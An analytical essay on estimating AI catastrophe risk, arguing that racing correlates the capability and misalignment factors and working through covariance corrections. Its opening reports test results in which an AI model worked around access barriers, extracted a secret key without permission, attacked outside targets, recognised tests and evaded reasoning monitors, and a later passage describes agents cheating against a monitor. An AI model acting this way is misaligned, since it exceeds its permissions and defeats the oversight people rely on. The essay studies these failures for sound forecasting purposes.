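OpenAI has more money and more alignment researchers than most of its rivals, and its models still fail alignment tests. Its account of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes these failures in unusual detail. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. The figures below come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

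| Behaviour in tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Misaligned outcome in workplace tasks, with the default policy for users | 8.0% | 3.0% |
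| Severe misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsified data labels, in Apollo Research's test | 36% | 0.17% |

These improvements came after OpenAI put extra effort into alignment. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company strengthened its safeguards, including by training Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably. OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows after Astra had finished training, so they could not have been part of that training. But many other things changed between the two models, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from alignment work.

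Rates fell to zero only in specially built tests. The simulated coding work was more realistic because OpenAI gave each model 54,218 tasks from its staff's past work. In that test, the rate of severe misbehaviour only halved. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and without asking permission, it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

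More serious misbehaviour appeared when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. This resembles OpenAI's own explanation of misbehaviour in coding, that models tend to assume anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

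Astra also seems to recognise tests more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the simulated coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such signs in about half of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because of these signs and because it had three days for testing.

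OpenAI found that Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags than the other model on the coding tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned being tested. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

The loss of monitorability also affects this comparison. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the coding tasks with a monitor, another model that judged the written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra received 34 severe flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. If the monitor's detection rate for severe misbehaviour was less than 47 percent as high for Astra as for Sol, Astra misbehaved severely more often. There is no evidence that the monitor's performance fell that far on ordinary work. OpenAI's most worrying results came when it told Astra to evade monitoring.

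### Three explanations, and what each does to the argument

A company that spends heavily on alignment still produced models like this, and then had to shelve the next one, GPT-6.1 Astra. One possible explanation is that alignment effort does little. The experiments are evidence against this for failures that researchers can already measure. But none of them measured whether a system would pursue goals that lead to a catastrophe, which is what the misalignment factor is about.

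Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. In a well-known example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Alignment training could fail in the same way, producing a model that behaves well wherever it has learned to expect a check.

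If alignment effort had no effect, the common-cause argument would lose its main causal path. Racing could still shrink alignment teams, but this wouldn't raise the misalignment factor. A race also wouldn't be more dangerous because the developer that did the least alignment work won it. Capability and misalignment might still rise together if more capable systems are harder to control, but racing would then matter only because it speeds up capability. The misalignment factor could still be high however intense the race was, and the leaders' larger alignment teams would offer no protection.

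Leading developers may also find more faults because they look harder. Suppose one company runs 1,000 tests on a model that fails 2 percent of them, and another runs 100 tests on a model that fails 10 percent. The first company will find 20 failures and the second 10, although the second model is five times as likely to fail. We know about Astra's attacks on simulated outside targets because OpenAI let AISI test for them and published the results. Companies that publish little may have models that are just as bad or worse.

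This explanation weakens one kind of evidence against premise 3 without disputing the premise itself, because the number of failures a developer publishes doesn't indicate whether its alignment work has succeeded. But more testing can't explain everything. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra were given the same tests, so the differences between them aren't due to one company testing more thoroughly than another. And no one needed a special test to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

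The common-cause argument is strongest if alignment effort helps but the need for it grows faster. Astra's results show how behaviour could improve while the danger increases. GPT-5.6 Sol had a severe flag about once in every 743 coding tasks, and Astra about once in every 1,595. If people gave Astra more than about 2.1 times as many such tasks as Sol, there would be more severe incidents in total. Each incident could also do more damage, because Astra is much better at hacking.

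Alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on it is harder to get. Chen and colleagues could try many ideas because testing each one took about half an hour of training. But they expect some harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, and they think researchers may need many long runs to observe these failures reliably.

If this is right, taking people or time away from alignment would be especially harmful. But the need for alignment work would also grow without a race, just more slowly. To blame racing for poor alignment, we would have to know how much better aligned a system of the same capability would be if its developer had spent longer on alignment. Gan's model of racing labs assumes that extra time makes a large difference. The experiments support the claim that it helps with known failures, but they don't show how much.

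AI itself could increase the amount of alignment work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers holds back progress on alignment. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. The developer with the most capable models might then be able to do the most alignment research, in which case greater capability would reduce misalignment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models can speed up alignment research as they have begun to speed up the development of their successors.

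The benefit of more alignment effort depends on whether people can check the work. Chen and colleagues' monitor detected cheating in 2.4 percent of the agents' attempts, mostly resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that training agents to satisfy reviewers will leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that different agents may share the same errors because they share weights and training data, so having several of them check a result would help less than it seems. Automated research may therefore help much more with failures that already have a good test than with those that nobody yet knows how to measure.

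## How much does racing change an estimate of catastrophe risk?

If racing raises both factors in the product model, we can calculate two different numbers: how much more dangerous an intense race is than a calm one, and how large an error a forecaster makes by multiplying the factors' averages and ignoring the race.

Take again a capability factor of 0.8 in an intense race and 0.4 in a calm one, with misalignment factors of 0.3 and 0.1. The chance of catastrophe is six times as high in the intense race (24 percent against 4), but if the two kinds of race are equally likely, the forecaster's mistake is only 2 percentage points. (These inputs are illustrative, as are all the others below except where a source gives them.)

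### The correction

For any two events, the probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities plus their covariance:

P(C and M) = P(C) × P(M) + covariance

Here C is the event that a system can cause a catastrophe, and M is the event that it has goals that would lead it to. To find the covariance that racing produces, let p be the probability of an intense race. Write C₁ and M₁ for the two factors in an intense race, and C₀ and M₀ for the factors in a calm one. Assume that the factors are independent once we know which kind of race it is. Then:

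- The true probability is pC₁M₁ + (1 − p)C₀M₀.
- The plain product is (pC₁ + (1 − p)C₀) × (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀).

Multiplying out the second line gives C₁M₁ a weight of p² instead of p, and C₀M₀ a weight of (1 − p)² instead of 1 − p. Both weights are too small by p(1 − p). The missing weight goes to two combinations that never occur, C₁M₀ and C₀M₁, which pair the capability of one kind of race with the misalignment of the other. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

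covariance = p(1 − p) × (C₁ − C₀) × (M₁ − M₀).

When p is 0.5, the covariance is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.02. It would be negative if racing raised capability but lowered misalignment.

The table shows how the error depends on p and on how rare the capability is. The misalignment factor is 0.3 or 0.1 throughout.

| Chance of an intense race | Capability 0.8 or 0.4: product | True value | Capability 0.10 or 0.01: product | True value |
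|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.0023 | 0.0039 |
| 50% | 0.120 | 0.140 | 0.0110 | 0.0155 |
| 90% | 0.213 | 0.220 | 0.0255 | 0.0271 |

The correction is smaller in absolute terms when the capability is rare, but it is a larger share of the estimate. At even odds of an intense race, it adds 41 percent to the product in the rare case and 17 percent in the other. Racing makes the rare capability ten times as likely, rather than twice as likely, so nearly all of the risk comes from the intense race, where misalignment is also worst.

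If racing raises both factors, the true value can't exceed the plain product divided by p, the probability of an intense race. The true value is therefore at most twice the plain product if a forecaster puts p at 50 percent, and at most about 11 percent above it if the forecaster puts p at 90 percent.

Racing can add a lot of risk even when the correction is small. In the bottom row, the correction is less than one percentage point, but making the race calm would cut the risk from 22 percent to 4 percent.

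The evidence needed depends on how the estimate will be used. A forecaster needs only the difference between intense and calm races, whatever causes it. If a technical breakthrough both set off a race and made systems more capable, the covariance would still matter to the forecast. But someone deciding whether to slow the race down needs to know how much of the difference racing itself causes, which takes much stronger evidence.

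### Longer chains of steps

The error grows when an estimate multiplies more than two probabilities. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related point about models in which catastrophe occurs only if all of humanity's several layers of protection fail. He argues that for someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another, the probability of catastrophe is higher than it first appears, because of how the layers relate to each other.

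Racing could weaken several layers at once, which would make their failures correlated. Suppose intense and calm races are equally likely, and each layer fails 80 percent of the time in an intense race and 20 percent of the time in a calm one. Each layer then fails half the time on average.

| Number of layers | Product of the averages | True chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 34% |
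| 4 | 6% | 21% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 13% |

The product is too low by about a quarter with two layers, and with six the true value is more than eight times the product. The two-factor formula doesn't cover these longer chains, but multiplying the factors within each kind of race and then averaging the results still works.

In this deliberately extreme example, racing has the same large effect on every layer. A layer that racing doesn't affect adds nothing to the error, and a layer that racing strengthens reduces it.

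### Careful leaders in a more dangerous race

Even if the leading developer is the most careful one in every race, capability and misalignment can still rise together overall. For example, there could be two developers and two kinds of race, all equally weighted.

| Case | Capability factor | Misalignment factor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm race, leader | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Calm race, follower | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
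| Intense race, leader | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.200 |
| Intense race, follower | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.175 |

The average capability factor is 0.45 and the average misalignment factor is 0.20, so their product is 0.09. The last column averages 0.1025, which is 0.0125 higher.

We can split that difference into a part within each kind of race and a part between them. Within the calm race, the averages multiply to 0.025 but the true value is 0.0175, so the covariance is −0.0075. Within the intense race it is also −0.0075, because the leader has the more capable system and the lower misalignment factor. From the calm race to the intense one, average capability rises by 0.4 and average misalignment by 0.2, so the formula gives +0.02 for the part between races. The total is 0.02 − 0.0075, or 0.0125.

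A comparison of developers at a single date shows only the negative part. The leading developers' better safety scores are evidence about that part, but not about the size or even the sign of the other part.

In this example, the leader's misalignment factor is 10 percentage points below the follower's. For the plain product to be right, that gap would have to average about 27 points across the two kinds of race, with everything else unchanged. A leader that is somewhat more careful than its follower would therefore not cancel the effect of racing, but one that is far more careful could.

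The leader is also more likely than the follower to cause a catastrophe in both races, despite being more careful. In the intense race, its chance is 20 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the follower, because the leader's system is more likely to be capable of causing one.

These figures are for one developer picked at random. The chance that at least one of the two causes a catastrophe depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. If their failures are unrelated once we know the kind of race, the chance is about 3.5 percent in a calm race and 34 percent in an intense one, or 19 percent on average. If the follower's system fails only in cases where the leader's does too, the average is 11 percent. Dependence between developers therefore lowers the estimate, while dependence between factors raises it. Leading companies train similar models in similar ways, so adding up their separate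 risks would probably overstate the total.

### When the capability arrives anyway

The covariance disappears if racing doesn't affect the capability factor, and over a long enough period it may not. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction, describes the American and Chinese governments acting together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Given those dates, racing would change the capability factor in a forecast with a 2035 deadline, but not in one with a 2045 deadline.

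Suppose a deal and no deal are equally likely, and the misalignment factors are still 0.3 for the race and 0.1 for the slower path.

| Forecast covers the period up to | Capability factor without a deal | With a deal | Plain product | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2035 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2045 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The correction is as large as it can be for these misalignment factors in 2035, when only the world without a deal has superintelligence. It falls to zero by 2045, when both worlds have superintelligence, but racing still triples the risk in the last row, from 10 percent to 30 percent.

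Nobody knows the arrival dates this exactly, so in a real forecast the covariance would shrink gradually as the deadline moved later. A calm race could also lead to a permanent decision not to build such systems, in which case the gap in capability would never close.

This limit probably matters more now than it did when Carlsmith chose 2070 as his deadline. In 2021 he gave the relevant systems a 65 percent chance of becoming feasible by then, which left plenty of room for racing to change that chance. With the same misalignment factors and even odds of intense racing, someone who now puts the chance at 99 percent with intense racing and 95 percent without it would get a correction of only 0.002. For a forecast that ends in 2030, the correction could be much larger.

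### When the estimate already includes the race

The second factor in a product can mean two things. A marginal estimate is the chance of misalignment averaged over every kind of race. A conditional estimate is the chance of misalignment given that a dangerously capable system exists. The first needs the covariance added and the second doesn't, because by definition

P(C and M) = P(C) × P(M given C).

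Learning that a dangerously capable system exists is evidence that the race was intense. With the same capability factors of 0.8 and 0.4, such systems are twice as likely to appear in the intense race, so learning that one has appeared raises the probability of an intense race from one half to two thirds. The chance of misalignment is then two thirds of 0.3 plus one third of 0.1, or 0.233. Multiplying this by the average capability factor of 0.6 gives the correct answer, 0.14, without a separate adjustment.

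A forecaster who had already arrived at 0.233 and added 0.02 for the covariance would count racing twice and get 0.16. This mistake is easy to make because readers can't tell from an estimate such as "a 20 percent chance that advanced AI is misaligned" which of the two probabilities its author meant.

Adding a correction for racing to Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate would count at least some of the effect of racing twice, because competition is already among his reasons for some of the probabilities behind it. Those probabilities are 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, and each one after the first is conditional on the earlier premises. For the third premise, that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, he mentions "dysfunctional competitive dynamics" that could make people willing to take the risk. For the fourth, that deployed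 systems will do great damage by seeking power, he expects less responsible actors to deploy first and others to feel pressure to follow.

His appendix has a small example of how conditioning changes an estimate. It restates the argument with three premises, omitting the one about strong incentives to build such systems, to which he had given 80 percent. The probability that alignment is much harder then drops from 40 percent to 35 percent, because without strong incentives fewer misaligned systems would look attractive enough to deploy. Together, the two figures imply a probability of about 15 percent in a world without strong incentives, since 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35. Incentives to build are not the same as race intensity, but they play the same role here because they raise the probability of a later premise.

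If Carlsmith did not fully account for racing, his estimate could be slightly too low. Suppose an intense race and a calm one are equally likely, and his 65 percent is the average of 80 percent in the intense race and 50 percent in the calm one. His other five numbers multiply to about 8 percent, which could be the average of 12 percent in the intense race and 4 percent in the calm one. Multiplying the two averages gives 5.2 percent, but multiplying within each case and then averaging gives the correct value, 5.8 percent.

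That is a small change compared with the other uncertainty in his estimate. When he tried low and high probabilities for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. He writes that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. He notes that drawing the premises' probabilities from distributions narrows the range a bit but misses some of the correlations between premises. He treats the product of the six probabilities as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

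### Low-risk worlds and the average

Drawing each premise's probability from a distribution can greatly change the conclusion about risk. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that averages mislead when people multiply conditional probabilities that are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6 percent for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and argues that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent.

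The essay uses Carlsmith's chain of steps, with probabilities from a survey of 42 people. A catastrophe requires every step, so a single very low probability makes the whole risk low. Most combinations contain at least one low probability. Simply averaging the survey's answers gave a risk of roughly 10 to 50 percent.

The risk in the most likely scenario can differ from the overall risk, and both estimates can be right. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 24 percent in an intense race and 4 percent in a calm one, and there is a 70 percent chance that the race is calm. Then we probably live in a world where the risk is 4 percent, but the overall risk is 10 percent because an intense race, though less likely, is much more dangerous. The 10 percent figure is the relevant one for a decision that depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

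The 1.6 percent comes from a geometric mean of odds, which gives high-risk worlds less weight than an ordinary average does. For two equally likely worlds with risks of 4 and 24 percent, the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a risk of about 10 percent. The ordinary average is 14 percent, which is how often catastrophe would happen if we could run history many times.

Dependence changes both the average and the spread. If somebody draws the capability and misalignment factors separately, each from its own pair of values, four worlds are equally likely:

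- 0.8 × 0.3, a risk of 24 percent
- 0.4 × 0.3, a risk of 12 percent
- 0.8 × 0.1, a risk of 8 percent
- 0.4 × 0.1, a risk of 4 percent

The average risk across the four worlds is 12 percent. But if race intensity sets both factors, the two middle worlds can't occur. The remaining two have risks of 24 and 4 percent, which average 14 percent.

Dependence only partly supports Bates. Half the worlds now have the lowest possible risk, up from a quarter, which fits the claim that we may well live in a low-risk world. But high-risk worlds are also more common, and they raise the overall probability. Both effects would be stronger in a chain of six steps. Critics also expected doubts about the structure of the chain to raise the estimate, but the essay holds that structure fixed.

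Bates recommends that funders put more effort into finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. If racing is a common cause, this recommendation becomes more useful because the question is easier to answer. Outsiders can observe how close developers are to each other much more easily than they can observe whether a future system will be misaligned.

### A faster takeoff and a regulated one

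Few forecasters have published separate estimates for different degrees of racing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation from August 2026, provides one pair of numbers. In its worked example, which Gan used for his model of racing labs, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Under a "safety case" regime, the chance falls to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China.

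In that regime, several independent organisations would have the same access to a company's systems as its employees. Each would estimate how much risk the company's planned work would create over a coming period, and the government would require companies to keep that risk below a limit.

We can put this pair into the formula by treating full speed and the regime as equally likely, with capability factors of 0.8 and 0.4 respectively. The capability factor is the chance that the takeoff happens before the forecast's deadline. Its values are illustrative and don't come from the AI Futures Project. The table also includes a less pessimistic pair from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which starts from 25 percent at full speed and assumes the regime cuts the danger by the same proportion as in the first pair.

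| Capability factor | Takeover risk, given a takeoff | Plain product | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 0.4 | 75% or 40% | 0.345 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 or 0.4 | 25% or 10% | 0.105 | 0.12 |
| 1 in both | 75% or 40% | 0.575 | 0.575 |

The covariance correction in the first row is 3.5 percentage points. Replacing 75 and 40 percent with 25 and 10 percent lowers the true value by 26 points, so for anyone unsure which pair is right, that uncertainty affects the estimate more than the covariance does.

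The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and gives the numbers "for the sake of example". The two percentages are also an imperfect fit for the misalignment factor because they measure the chance of a takeover given a takeoff. They therefore depend partly on whether people contain a misaligned system, and they leave out any danger after the takeoff ends.

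In the regulated case, companies would still compete beneath the limit, and the United States would still compete with China. The proposal would relax the limit if China accelerated. This continued racing could be why the risk stays as high as 40 percent. In Gan's model, a common rule on speed cuts the risk much further. But that rule can stretch the takeoff to almost six years, while the AI Futures Project thinks the United States acting alone could gain a year or so at most, because China would need about that long to catch up if American companies stopped.

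The 35-point difference also doesn't measure the effect of racing alone, because some of it would come from changes other than the slower pace. The limit would give a company a reason to withdraw a model it caught trying to align its successor to itself instead of to people. It would also reward companies for choosing safer designs that cost more to run, such as models whose reasoning people can read.

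### More months, less risk in each

The AI Futures Project converts its 40 percent risk into a limit of roughly 1 percent per company per month, assuming three companies. At that rate, the combined risk reaches 40 percent in about 17 months, close to the length of a full-speed takeoff. At full speed, a 75 percent risk over 18 months is about 2.5 percent per company per month.

If the regime used the extra year and stretched the takeoff to 30 months, a constant 1 percent a month would add up to about 60 percent. Keeping the total at 40 would require a limit of about 0.6 percent. A slower race therefore lowers the total only if the risk in each month falls faster than the number of months rises. (The AI Futures Project expects the risk to be lower early in the takeoff and higher later, so a real limit would vary.)

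The AI Futures Project objects to holding capability research to a fixed share of computing power throughout the takeoff, because most of the time gained would come early, while systems were still relatively weak. It would prefer to slow down late, when moving fast is most dangerous and the AI systems themselves could do more of the alignment work. Two races of the same length can therefore carry quite different risks depending on when developers slow down, and a forecaster who describes a race only as intense or calm will miss this.

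### How to make the estimate

The safest method never multiplies averages across different races, so it needs no covariance formula:

1. Fix the deadline, and say what a system would have to be able to do to count as dangerously capable.
2. Describe at least two kinds of race, by how much developers gain from being first and how close their rivals are, and give each a probability.
3. For each kind of race, estimate how likely each developer is to be in the lead.
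4. For each combination of race and leader, estimate the chance of a dangerously capable system by the deadline. Then estimate the chance that such a system, built by that developer in that race, would be misaligned.
5. Multiply the two factors within each combination, weight the results by how likely the combinations are, and add them up.

In this example, one developer is careful, the other is hasty, and calm and intense races are equally likely. The careful developer leads 70 percent of calm races but only 40 percent of intense ones, because haste helps more when rivals are close.

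| Race and leader | Weight | Capability factor | Misalignment factor | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, careful | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.011 |
| Calm, hasty | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.009 |
| Intense, careful | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.032 |
| Intense, hasty | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.084 |

The contributions add up to 13.6 percent, while multiplying the average factors gives 11.7 percent. The method counts only the leader's system. If followers a few months behind could also cause a catastrophe, the estimate needs rows for them and a judgement about how often they would fail when the leader didn't.

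Whoever fills in the table should estimate misalignment last, taking the race and the leader in each row as given. Starting with one general figure for misalignment and adjusting it slightly for each row would repeat the mistake Carlsmith warned about, which is failing to imagine that the earlier premises are true.

None of this makes the inputs more trustworthy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* questions whether the specific risk figures cited in policy debates are justified, though it does not object to such forecasting as an academic exercise. Its criticism applies even more strongly to a table like this one, which requires more judgements than a single product does, and there are no past catastrophes to check them against.

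The table can show which judgements matter. If racing had no effect on who led, the total would fall from 13.6 to 11.8 percent. It would fall to 7.8 percent if racing had no effect on capability, and to 6.9 percent if racing had no effect on how well each developer aligned its systems. With these inputs, disagreement about whether careless developers win races would change the estimate by less than two points, while disagreement about whether racing makes each developer less careful could halve it.
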